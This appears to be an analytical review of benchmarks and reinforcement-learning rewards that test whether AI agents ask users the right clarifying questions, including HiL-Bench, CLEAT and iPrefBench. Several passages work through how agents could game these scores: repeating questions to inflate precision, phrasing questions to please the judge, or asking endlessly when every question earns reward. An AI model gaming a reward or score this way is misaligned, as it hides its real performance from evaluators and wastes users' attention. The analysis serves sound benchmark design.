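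Most of the gaps can't be detected from the instruction alone. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the text of the database tasks and the ask action, it recovered 11% of the missing facts, compared with 61% when it could also inspect the database and run queries. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the instruction itself. Part of the drop may also occur because an agent without tools gives up sooner.

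Phone tasks have gaps of this kind too, such as the two versions of a résumé that an agent finds only when it opens the Downloads folder. An agent couldn't do well on a benchmark of such tasks by asking about everything at the start.

### Ask-F1

Ask-F1 is the F1 score of two shares, which the team computes over all the tasks in a domain:

- Precision = questions judged relevant to a missing fact / all questions
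- Recall = missing facts recovered by a relevant question / all missing facts

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions to recover four of five missing facts. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%.

If no question repeats an earlier one, Ask-F1 equals 2 × (facts recovered) / (questions asked + missing facts). Another question therefore raises the expected score if its chance of recovering a new fact is more than half the current Ask-F1. An agent at 57.5% gains by asking if that chance is above 29%, and an agent at 30% gains if it is above 15%. Like UIQ, Ask-F1 is more lenient towards agents that are doing badly.

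The score also depends on the judge's accuracy. On questions that people had labelled, 97% of those the judge accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones. The team prioritized the first figure because it considered rejecting valid questions the worse error, but that is a reason to raise the second. The judge rejects about one valid question in eleven, which lowers the agent's precision and means it has to rephrase the question to get the fact. If these errors are independent, a perfect agent would get the response "irrelevant question" at least once on about 30% of tasks with four missing facts.

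### Repeated questions count as precise

The formula for precision counts a question as relevant if it asks about a missing fact, even if the agent has already learned that fact. Suppose the agent in the example replaces its 46 irrelevant questions with 46 rewordings of its first useful question. All 50 questions are now relevant, so precision is 100% and Ask-F1 is 88.9%. An agent that asks only the four useful questions gets the same score.

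Repeated questions can even offset irrelevant ones in the score. If an agent recovers four of the five facts and also asks six irrelevant questions, its precision is 4/10 and its Ask-F1 is 53%. If it then repeats useful questions ten times in total, its precision rises to 14/20 and its Ask-F1 to 75%. iPrefBench avoids this by crediting only requests for new facts.

The published scores show no sign of such padding. Claude asked 4.5 questions per database task with a precision of 54.3%, or about 2.4 relevant questions. It recovered 61.2% of an average of four missing facts, which is also about 2.4. The number of relevant questions matches the number of recovered facts, within rounding, for all four models in the main table and in both domains. Either the agents almost never repeated a question that had worked, or the scoring program already ignores repeats. Training on the formula as printed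 would still give a model an incentive to repeat questions.

### Results

The table shows the main results, though the paper's text gives slightly different figures for some of them. Success means the agent passed a task in at least one of three tries, which is generous, since a user normally gets only one attempt.

| Model | Tasks | Success, all facts given | Success, ask action | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
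|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
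| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Success falls by 51 to 81 points when agents have to ask for the facts instead of being given them. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agents lack judgement about when to ask, not skill. A simple calculation supports this conclusion. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of recovering each of four facts, it would recover all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks. It passed 39.3% of the database tasks, so missed facts alone could account for most of the drop.

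Ask-F1 can still rank agents differently from task success. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude (35.6% against 29.9%) but passed only two tasks, while Claude passed about 14. Claude asked more questions per task (4.7 against 1.8), so it recovered more facts but also wasted more questions. A user who dislikes interruptions might prefer GPT-5.4's questions, but it would rarely finish the task.

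The team also read failed runs and reported that Claude often noticed it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. It did so in 45% of one class of failures on database tasks. However, that class had only 20 runs, and Claude had no ask action in them, so it had little choice. With the ask action, it did so in eight of 20 runs (40%), which is better evidence for the team's point.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, the online leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Muse Wonder at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-5.4 at 9.7%. These figures are probably the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. They aren't fully comparable with the paper's, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% across both domains in the paper. But if agents still can't pass a task without every missing fact, the best ones now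 recover most of those facts. The leaderboard gives one number per agent, so it doesn't show how many needless questions each one asks.

Leaving out the question counts can mislead even the people who run the benchmark. Scale Labs notes that GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed about 20% of tasks in the spring, although GLM had a much lower Ask-F1 (30% against 43%). It explains that GLM asks fewer questions but makes better use of the answers. However, the two models' precision and recall imply that GLM asked more questions, about seven per task compared with fewer than five for Gemini.

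### From Ask-F1 to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a number for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high number. Ask-F1 works poorly as that number because the model would receive it only at the end, with no indication of which questions had helped. Trinh and colleagues therefore replaced it with a reward in two parts:

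- Each question earns +0.3 if it targets a missing fact, and −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a question about a fact the agent already has.
- At the end, the agent earns the share of missing facts that it recovered.

The first part penalises repeated questions, which the formula for precision does not. Neither part depends on whether the agent completes the task.

This reward and Ask-F1 can rank agents differently, although the team writes that the reward preserves Ask-F1's objective. For example, on a task with four missing facts, an agent that asks two good questions and stops earns 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1, and its Ask-F1 is 67%. An agent that recovers all four facts but also asks ten irrelevant questions earns 4 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.2, and its Ask-F1 is 44%. The second agent gets a slightly higher reward despite its much lower Ask-F1.

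On such a task, a new fact is worth 0.55 (0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end), which equals the penalty for five and a half irrelevant questions. The model therefore gains on average from any question with more than about a 15% chance of recovering a new fact. This low threshold encourages a model that hardly ever asks to start experimenting. But a model whose questions succeed less often than that scores higher by asking nothing, which gives a score of zero. The team added a rule that the final part is zero unless the agent recovers at least one fact, and says this prevents the model from learning never to ask. The rule has no effect, because the final part is based on the share of facts recovered and would already be zero.

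### What the training changed

The team trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 others from the same domain. It then did the same with the other domain. *HiL Bench* plots these results:

| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
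| Coding | Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Database | Success | 11% | | 24% |
| Coding | Success | 1% | | 7% |

With 30 test tasks, the gains in success amount to about four more database tasks and two more coding tasks. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so they are presumably averages over several evaluations.

Training on the other domain produced a little under half of the gain in Ask-F1. *HiL Bench* calls this the most important finding and takes it to mean that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, not rules specific to databases. But the model may have learned something simpler, such as asking narrow questions about single values. That would help in both domains, because they use the same ask action and the same judge, which rejects broad questions.

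In the paper's plot, precision and recall both rose in both domains, so the model didn't game the reward by asking many more questions, which would have raised recall but lowered precision. It could still have learned phrasings that the judge tends to accept. Ask-F1 wouldn't reveal this, because the same judge scores the questions in training and in the test. But programs grade the finished work, so the rise in success suggests that the answers were useful.

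Neither result rules out that the trained model asks questions even when nothing is missing. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three missing facts, so an agent that has learned to expect about four gaps per task isn't penalized for it. On a phone, where most requests may be complete, this habit would annoy users. Running the trained model on the original, complete versions of the tasks and counting its questions would show whether it has the habit.

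Other researchers train on both kinds of task. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studies agents that must work out which object a user means. Before training, the model asked on 51.9% of the episodes that needed no question and asked nothing on 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. One trained version asked on every ambiguous episode and on no others. The setting is much simpler than a phone, because the agent can nearly always decide whether to ask by checking if more than one candidate is left.

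### CLEAT: comparing asking with carrying on

HiL-Bench's reward relies on a list of facts that people judged to be necessary. *CLEAT*, from October 2026, instead estimates how much each question improves the result for the agent being trained. Suppose a user has left out an arrival deadline, and the agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking about the deadline would help the agent choose, while asking about airlines would only tell it something about the user.

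The training repeats these steps:

1. Pause the agent partway through a task. A separate component lists up to six things it could ask about.
2. Continue from that point five times with the same hidden user goal. In two runs, the agent carries on by itself and can still ask questions of its own. In two, it first asks the question that looks most promising. In the fifth, it first asks a different question from the list.
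3. Score each run by its result on the task, minus any cost the benchmark sets for questions.
4. Subtract the average score of the runs that carried on from the average score of the runs that asked. The difference is the estimated value of the question.
5. Train a small controller to predict this value, and train the agent on the same scores.

In the flight example, suppose the two runs that continue without asking score 1 and 0, and the two that ask about the deadline both score 1. The estimated value of the deadline question is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Only one run asks about the airline, and it will score 0 or 1, so that question will appear to be worth −0.5 or +0.5, although its true value is zero. The controller needs many such comparisons before these chance errors average out.

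When the agent is in use, the controller asks the user the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, it lets the agent continue.

This value is close to a graded version of decisiveness, since it compares runs with and without the answer. It also changes as the agent learns. In one task, the user asked for a script that computes an average from a data file but didn't say which column to use. Before training, the agent picked the first column. Afterwards, it wrote a script that lets the user name the column, so it no longer needed to ask. In a travel task, the user's answer was that they wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied the phrase into a search that failed, while the trained agent found a suitable itinerary, so the same answer became more valuable with training. When the team stopped updating the controller during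 training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across all six settings tested.

The agent, built on a model with 4 billion parameters, had the highest average score in all ten main comparisons. On travel planning, it scored 63.7%, and the best alternative scored 50.5%. Qwen3-30B-A3B both simulated the user and graded the benchmarks that needed a model as judge, so the agent may have learned some of that model's quirks. But the agent also led where the test environment supplied the score, including in two environments it hadn't trained on, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

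Training a GUI agent this way requires a phone or computer that can be reset to an earlier state. Otherwise, an email sent in the first run would still be there in the second. Emulators can save and restore their state, but this may not reset apps that depend on live servers.

### Rewarding information

Some training methods reward a question for the information it provides, which is easier to measure than its effect on the result. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the MobileWorld team) compares how likely the agent's next action was given the user's reply with how likely the same action would have been if the reply had been "No information found". The reward grows with the difference, so an agent gets credit for a question that changed what it did, even if it later fails the task. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also rewards information gain, in addition to rewarding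 the final answer. It warns that the reward can drift during training if the model being trained also computes the gain.

A reply can change what an agent does without improving its performance. *CLEAT* tested this by choosing which questions to try in training by how much they revealed about the user's intent, instead of by their estimated value. The resulting agents scored lower in all six settings. On airline customer service, they passed 23.3% of tasks, compared with 35.0% for the full method and 26.7% with no guidance. The gap between 23.3% and 26.7% is within the variation between training runs. The score may be low because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

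### Asking rate and judgement

*CLEAT* also reports how often agents ask on IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and complete instructions. The vague ask rate is the share of vague instructions on which the agent asks before answering. Judgement accuracy is the share of all instructions on which the agent decides correctly, either asking when the instruction is vague or proceeding when it is complete. Methods with similar ask rates differed substantially in accuracy.

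This can happen because the first measure leaves out the complete instructions. Suppose a test has 50 vague and 50 complete instructions, and two agents each ask on 43 of the vague ones, or 86%. If the first agent also asks on nine of the complete ones, it is right in 43 + 41 = 84 cases. If the second agent asks on 30 of them, it is right in 43 + 20 = 63. A benchmark that contains only interaction tasks would give both agents the same score.

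The CLEAT agent had a vague ask rate of 85.6% and an accuracy of 84.0%. Accuracy averages over vague and complete instructions, so the agent must have been right on less than 84% of the complete ones and asked needlessly on more than 16% of them. This is probably partly because CLEAT sets the penalty for asking a question to zero unless the benchmark specifies one. The controller then asks whenever it predicts any benefit, and the highest of six uncertain predictions will often be slightly above zero even when no question would help.

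Training on task results alone hardly improved this judgement. The model was right on 65.7% of the instructions before training and 66.1% after training with GRPO, a standard method that compares the scores of several runs.

### What each reward teaches

The table compares four rewards on an invented task with four missing facts. The agent has a 90% chance of success if it recovers all four and 5% otherwise. In the last column, success adds 1 and each question subtracts 0.1.

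| What the agent does | 1 per question | 1 per relevant question | HiL-Bench's reward | Success minus 0.1 per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing and guesses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Asks about one fact only | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Asks about each fact once | 4 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Asks about each fact once, plus 16 irrelevant questions | 20 | 4 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Asks about each fact five times | 20 | 20 | 0.6 | −1.1 |

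A model rewarded for every question will learn to ask until it runs out of steps, regardless of what it asks. No one seems to have trained a GUI agent this way, but when Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask questions, its average run on information-gathering requests in users' own words grew from 37 steps to 50, and completion did not improve.

If relevant questions earn points and the rest carry no penalty, the model has no reason to be selective. It can ask about everything, since some of its questions will be relevant, and if repeats count, it can ask the same thing again. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that calls chemistry tools, which was rewarded for necessary calls and not penalized for extra ones. The model made 18.3 calls per problem when about three were needed, and half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It made 98% of the necessary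 calls, but on 97% of problems it used up its limit of 16 calls without giving an answer. Adding precision to the reward brought the number of calls to within 0.1 of what was needed. An agent trained on question recall alone could well ask its user too many questions for the same reason.

Penalties for bad questions help, but their sizes matter. In *When and What to Ask*, a question receives a penalty of 0.8 if it targets no missing point, a reward of 0.8 if it targets at least one, and a reward of 1.0 if it covers them all. If the rewards for successive turns add up, a model earns 1.6 for raising two points in separate messages but only 1.0 for raising both at once, so the reward favours more interruptions. A penalty of 2.0 for still asking on the last turn at least makes the model stop. *Asking What Matters* scores the shares of questions that are non-redundant, distinct and answerable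 by the user, so a model gains nothing just by asking more. The check for distinct questions also keeps the model from learning a few stock questions that almost any user could answer.

Success minus a fee comes closest to what a user wants, because it includes the trade-off in the two Kevins example. With the table's fee of 0.1, a question is worth asking only if the answer raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Each repeated or irrelevant question lowers the score by 0.1, and no judge has to identify it. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) achieves a similar effect by shrinking the final reward with every step, which stops the agent from asking indefinitely.

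It is hard to get a weak model to start asking questions. As the second row shows, an agent that recovers one fact out of four is penalized for asking and still fails, so it does worse than one that guesses. A model that begins by asking one question at a time may learn to stop asking before it ever gets all four answers and passes. HiL-Bench avoids this by rewarding the agent for each fact as it is recovered.

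An agent's skill also affects whether it learns to ask. If a GUI agent passes only 30% of tasks even when it has every fact, four questions can raise its average score by at most 0.3 but incur a penalty of 0.4, so it will learn not to ask, although its questions may be the right ones. With a penalty of 0.02 per question, it would learn to ask, but a more capable agent trained with the same penalty would also interrupt the user for a gain of three percentage points.

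## iPrefBench: whether the answer was already in the user's history

HiL-Bench excludes any missing fact that an agent could find in the files, so asking about a missing fact is always justified there. On a phone, asking is often unjustified because the owner's past bookings, orders, payments and messages may already contain the answer. For example, a user who says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant's name, the time and the party size. Past reservations show which restaurant is the usual one, so the agent shouldn't need to ask about it, but they don't show how many people are coming tomorrow.

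iPrefBench, which Ning and colleagues published in October 2026, separates these two cases. Its designers label a missing fact "inferable" if the user's history settles it and "ask-only" if the agent can get it only from the user. A question about the restaurant is relevant, but iPrefBench counts it as unnecessary.

### KnowU-Bench: a history without labels

Some earlier benchmarks gave agents both a history and a simulated user, but did not record which of the two held each fact. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 42 fully specified tasks, 86 that depend on the user's preferences, and 64 in which the agent gets no instruction and must decide whether to act. On the preference tasks, the agent receives a log of the user's past activity, while the simulated user has a profile that the agent never sees. If the user says "order lunch for me today", the agent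 can work out the user's diet from the log or ask about it.

To score the questions, the team adapted MobileWorld's UIQ:

- Interaction Efficiency = average over tasks of (task score / number of queries), with zero queries counted as one

Unlike UIQ, this formula gives full credit to an agent that passes without asking, which makes sense when the log may hold the answer. However, it doesn't penalize the first question, so an agent that asks for the name of the usual restaurant scores the same as one that looks it up. As in UIQ, a second message halves the score.

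Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in the study, asked 0.4 questions per preference task and passed 44.2% of these tasks. Chen, Lu and colleagues read its failed runs and attributed two-thirds of the failures to insufficient clarification. In one, a user wanted to remove clothes they didn't like from a shopping cart. The log contained too little about the user's taste, but the agent browsed the cart without asking. This fault was visible in the run, but the score doesn't reflect it or show how many of the agents' questions had answers in the log. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also combines histories with a simulated user, and lets users' preferences change over time, but it doesn't label the source of each fact either.

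### The tasks and the history

iPrefBench runs on an iPhone simulator from Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*. It has 26 imitation apps filled with the data of one fictional user, a San Francisco professional named Jordan Avery. In iOSWorld, agents had to search the apps for Jordan's habits and had no way to ask. Ning and colleagues added an ask action and turned the apps' data into a list of 3,051 dated events in plain language, such as a transfer of $300 to savings. The agent normally gets the whole list before it starts.

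The 130 tasks average about two inferable facts and 0.9 ask-only facts each. In 76 tasks, at least one ask-only fact is missing, so the agent should not need to ask anything in the other 54. In 35 tasks, the evidence for an inferable fact is in a different app from the one where the agent must use it. For example, the agent may have to choose a restaurant in a booking app based on Jordan's ratings in a review app.

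Another 34 tasks test whether the agent relies on history too much. In 11, the instruction contradicts a habit. For example, Jordan usually takes the cheapest ride but asks for a premium one. In 10, the habit has changed recently. In the remaining 13, the usual choice is unavailable and the agent should tell the user.

A language model judges each run against a list of criteria. Some concern the operation itself, such as whether a reservation exists, and others concern choices that depend on the user, such as the restaurant, time and party size. A run succeeds only if it meets every criterion. Unlike AppWorld-UL, iPrefBench doesn't require the agent to ask the user anything, so an agent that guesses correctly can still succeed.

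### Recall and precision

The questions get two scores of their own:

- Recall = ask-only facts the agent asked about / all ask-only facts
- Precision = ask-only facts the agent asked about / all information requests

The numerator counts each fact once, while the denominator of precision counts every request, so repeated requests lower precision. The team sums the counts over all tasks before dividing.

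iPrefBench counts information requests, not messages. A question about the time and the party size counts as two requests, while "7:00 or 7:30?" counts as one. In one task, Jordan wants to repay a friend for a concert ticket. The agent asked who the friend was, then asked how much to pay in a second message. Its recall and precision would have been the same if it had asked both at once.

Suppose three agents receive the restaurant request:

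- Agent A books the usual restaurant and accepts the time and party size that the app has filled in.
- Agent B asks, "What time tomorrow, and for how many people?"
- Agent C asks, "Which restaurant do you mean, what time, and for how many people?" Later, it asks for the time again.

| | Messages | Requests | Ask-only facts asked about | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/2 = 0% | Undefined |
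| Agent B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Agent C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |

Agent C makes two unnecessary requests, one for the restaurant and one for a time it already had. If Jordan had no history of reservations, the restaurant would also be something an agent could learn only by asking. Agent C's precision would then be 3/4, or 75%, with the same questions, and Agent B's recall would fall to 2/3.

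If one agent behaved in these three ways on three such tasks, its recall and precision would both be 4/6. The task on which it asks nothing lowers recall and leaves precision unchanged, so iPrefBench avoids the problem AmbiBench has with such tasks. But an agent that asked only one question in the whole benchmark, and it was a good one, would have a precision of 100%, so precision means little without recall.

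The judge is given only the agent's questions and the list of ask-only facts, not the replies. An agent therefore gets credit for a fact as soon as it asks, and loses precision if an unhelpful reply forces it to ask again. Any request that matches nothing on the list counts as unnecessary, whether the answer was in the history, the request was irrelevant, or it was sensible but the designers hadn't anticipated it. The published precision doesn't separate these cases, so it doesn't show how often agents asked for something they could have looked up.

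### Results

The third and fourth columns show how often each agent made the right choice on inferable and ask-only facts.

| Model | Success | Inferable facts right | Ask-only facts right | Recall | Precision | Ask actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% | 0.20 |
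| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |

Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required phone operations but passed only 47.7% of the tasks, mostly because it made the wrong choices for Jordan.

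All the agents asked too little. An agent that sent one message on each of the 76 tasks with an ask-only fact would average 0.58 ask actions per task, but the highest average was 0.35. The recall figures are all consistent with a total of 113 ask-only facts, of which Opus asked about 50 and Gemini 3.7 Flash about 12. By the same calculation, Opus made 76 requests, 26 of them unnecessary. It left out 63 facts it needed to ask for, more than twice the number of unnecessary requests.

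When the agents did ask, their questions were well phrased. Ning and colleagues also had a judge rate whether each message was specific, whether the user could answer it, and whether it listed the options when there were only a few. The average scores ranged from 94% to 100%.

Every agent got a larger share of ask-only facts right than it asked about (its recall). Kimi K3 asked about 15.9% of them but got 39.3% right. The first figure is a share of all these facts and the second is an average over tasks, which could explain part of the difference. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the rest, even though the designers tried to choose values that differ from the apps' defaults.

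### Silent guesses and silent defaults

When an agent doesn't ask for an ask-only fact, Ning and colleagues call it a silent guess if the agent noticed that the fact was missing and a silent default if it didn't.

In their example of a silent guess, Jordan wants a ride with friends. The agent considers the group's size, assumes it is four at most, and books a car with one seat too few. In their example of a silent default, Jordan wants a round trip for "a few days coming up". The agent books the dates the app has filled in without ever considering them.

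An agent that decides a detail without asking can leave the phone in the same state as one that overlooks it. For example, a reservation for two may mean that the agent considered the party size and settled on two, or that it never looked at the field. Both agents have a recall of zero. To tell them apart, the team read the short explanation the agent must write before each action, although an agent may consider something without writing it down.

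The two faults probably need different remedies. An agent that accepts defaults has to learn to notice which form fields depend on the user, while one that guesses has already noticed them and has to become more willing to ask. Qwen3.8-27B often wrote something like "should I ask?" in its reasoning and then gave reasons to guess instead.

Agents show similar faults with inferable facts. They can overlook a preference, such as Jordan's habit of choosing bar seating at certain kinds of restaurant, or notice one and get it wrong. The team labelled every failed run of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, and found at least one of the four faults in 89% of Sonnet's and 84% of Qwen's. It did not label successful runs, so it did not count the guesses and defaults that happened to be right.

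Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's usual choice was unavailable, which suggests that an obvious obstacle prompts more questions than an empty or pre-filled field does. Even then, they often didn't ask. In one case, a user named Jordan wanted to reorder a cream-coloured tumbler that had sold out, and would have accepted a black one. The agent bought a rose one without asking and didn't mention the colour when it finished.

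### Asking before the task starts

In a second experiment, Ning and colleagues added a clarification phase. Before opening any app, the agent read the request and the history and wrote a question for each detail it could not determine. They prompted it to ask only about details that the history left unclear, and to return an empty list if there were none.

| | Sonnet 5, normal run | Sonnet 5, with the phase | Qwen3.8-27B, normal run | Qwen3.8-27B, with the phase |
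|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Inferable facts right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Ask-only facts right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Ask actions per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

Sonnet passed 19 more tasks and Qwen passed 12 more. This is good evidence that both models could already phrase the necessary questions but seldom considered whether to ask on their own.

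The increase in unnecessary requests is clearer in counts than in percentages. Assuming there are 113 ask-only facts, Sonnet went from 48 requests to 226. It asked about 96 ask-only facts, up from 29, and made 130 unnecessary requests, up from 19, or an average of one per task. Only 38% of the added requests were for a new ask-only fact. Qwen was more selective. It went from 34 requests to 128, of which 50 were unnecessary, and 57% of the added requests were for a new ask-only fact. A combined score like Ask-F1 would rise from 36% to 57% for Sonnet, despite the 111 additional requests that Jordan didn't need to answer.

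Qwen's results also show that a query count doesn't measure whether an agent asks for the right facts. With the clarification phase, Qwen averaged 0.84 ask actions per task, close to the average of about 0.87 ask-only facts per task. But it missed 31% of those facts, and 39% of its requests were unnecessary.

Sonnet's extra questions hardly affected the inferable facts, which it got right about 74% of the time in both conditions. Errors on these facts probably explain much of why it still failed 46% of the tasks after asking about 85% of the ask-only facts.

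A phase before the task also works better for gaps visible in the request than for gaps that appear during the work. The agent can notice that a dinner request lacks a time, but it can't know that the tumbler has sold out until it opens the shop. To catch later gaps like those in HiL-Bench, it would also need to stop and reconsider during the task.

### Why more history raised precision but not recall

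Ning and colleagues also varied how much history the agent received, from none, through selections of the most relevant events, to the full list. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable facts right without any history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. The full list brought no further improvement. With more history, agents asked fewer questions and their precision rose, but their recall did not improve. Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, or from about 38 ask-only facts to 24.

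The rise in precision follows from the formulas. Without a history, an agent may ask which restaurant Jordan means, at what time, and for how many people. Only the last two questions are about ask-only facts, so precision is 67%. With the history, the agent no longer needs to ask about the restaurant. If it asks only the other two questions, precision rises to 100%. Recall stays the same because it covers only facts absent from the history.

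Part of this improvement comes from the labels, which count the restaurant as inferable even for an agent that hasn't received the history. Asking about the restaurant therefore lowers that agent's precision. The agent might still find past reservations in the booking app, but its question is much more reasonable than it would be from an agent with the full list.

The fall in Qwen's recall is harder to explain. An agent that has to ask about the restaurant may ask about the time and party size in the same message. If it already knows the restaurant from the history, it has no obvious reason to contact the user and may never ask about the rest. The agent may also assume that tomorrow's dinner is for two because Jordan's last several dinners were. The team found that Qwen sometimes read too much into past behaviour in this way, but didn't test how much either explanation contributes to the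 fall.

### Checks on the simulated user and the judges

Claude Sonnet 5 plays Jordan, the simulated user, from a profile of Jordan's habits and the values of the ask-only facts. Ning and colleagues read all 89 exchanges between Jordan and four of the agents. In 86 of them (96.6%), Jordan's reply was faithful to this information and answered exactly what the agent had asked. In one of the other three, Jordan volunteered the time of a reservation. The remaining two were on tasks with no ask-only facts, where the agent asked an unnecessary question and Jordan had to improvise.

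This last fault could be more common in the clarification experiment, where Sonnet made about seven times as many unnecessary requests. The 89 exchanges match the number of messages the four agents sent in the main runs, so the check probably didn't cover that experiment. In PersonaCUABench, invented answers to forced questions made an agent fail tasks it would otherwise have passed.

Sonnet also judges the runs and the questions. Two people checked 100 runs, 50 each:

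| What the judge decided | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a run met a criterion | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| Whether a task succeeded | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Whether the agent asked about an ask-only fact | 95.2% | 0.90 |
| How many unnecessary requests it made | 93.9% | 0.82 |

The two people checked different runs, so their agreement with each other can't be measured. Sonnet was one of the seven agents under test, so it might have favoured its own work when judging. The team had Gemini 3.7 Flash judge all the main runs again, and its recall decisions matched Sonnet's 99.1% of the time. This makes bias in the judging unlikely, but it doesn't show whether Sonnet, when playing Jordan, understands its own questions better than those of other models.

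The checks show that the judge matches questions to the list of ask-only facts reliably. They don't show that the list is right.

### Who decides that the history is enough

In iPrefBench, the designers decide whether the answer was already in the user's history. Eight reviewers checked the candidate tasks and accepted a fact as inferable only if the history stated it explicitly or showed a dominant pattern. When the evidence was weak or mixed, they edited Jordan's data until it supported a clear preference.

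This makes the labels more dependable, but it also removes the cases in which an agent most needs judgement. If a user has eaten at one restaurant six times this year and at another five times, an agent could sensibly ask which one is "usual", but iPrefBench has few, if any, tasks like that. Precision on iPrefBench therefore measures how well agents avoid asking questions that the user's history clearly answers, and an agent could score well on it but still handle mixed evidence badly.

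Some cases are debatable even after the editing. In one, Jordan asks the agent to start recording "my usual morning workout", which was a run for a long time but has been a bike ride for the past month. The designers label the ride as inferable, and the agent that recorded a run failed. If it had asked "Run or ride?", it could have passed, but the question would have lowered its precision. Many users would prefer that question to the wrong recording.

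One way to handle such cases is to add a third label for facts on which careful reviewers disagree, and to exclude questions about those facts from the precision score. Neither asking about such a fact nor inferring it correctly would then lower an agent's score.

An agent also needs stronger evidence to skip a question when a mistake would be more serious. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, like the assistant from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, weighs the benefit of an answer against the penalty for asking. In one test, it must predict a user's next flight choice after seeing five earlier ones. In the example of the two Kevins, an agent that was 90% sure should not ask a question with a penalty of 0.2. If a correct choice were worth 10 instead of 1, the same question could gain 1, more than the penalty, and would be worth asking. A history that makes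 a question about a playlist unnecessary may therefore be too weak for a non-refundable flight, but iPrefBench's labels don't reflect this difference.

Users also differ in how much they want an agent to assume. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, simulated four users with 14 preferences each about how an assistant should behave, including how much it should do without asking. In 18 of the 56 cases, the same user wanted different behaviour at work and in private life. One person might let an agent send work messages freely but want to approve any message to family. Agents without memory chose the user's preferred behaviour 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Agents with the best of four memory systems chose it 59.2% of the time after 99 sessions with that user. iPrefBench has only one user, so it can't show whether an agent adapts to people who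 want it to assume more or less.

Other facts don't fit either label. In *MemU-Bench*, the missing details are in the history, but the user may have forgotten them, so searching the history works better than asking. GPT-5.5 passed 23.7% of the benchmark's tasks without the history and 73.7% with an organised memory of it. In *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel, some preferences don't exist until the agent presents an option. A user buying running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates but want them once the agent mentions a pair that has them. The user's history doesn't contain that preference, and asking at the start wouldn't reveal it.

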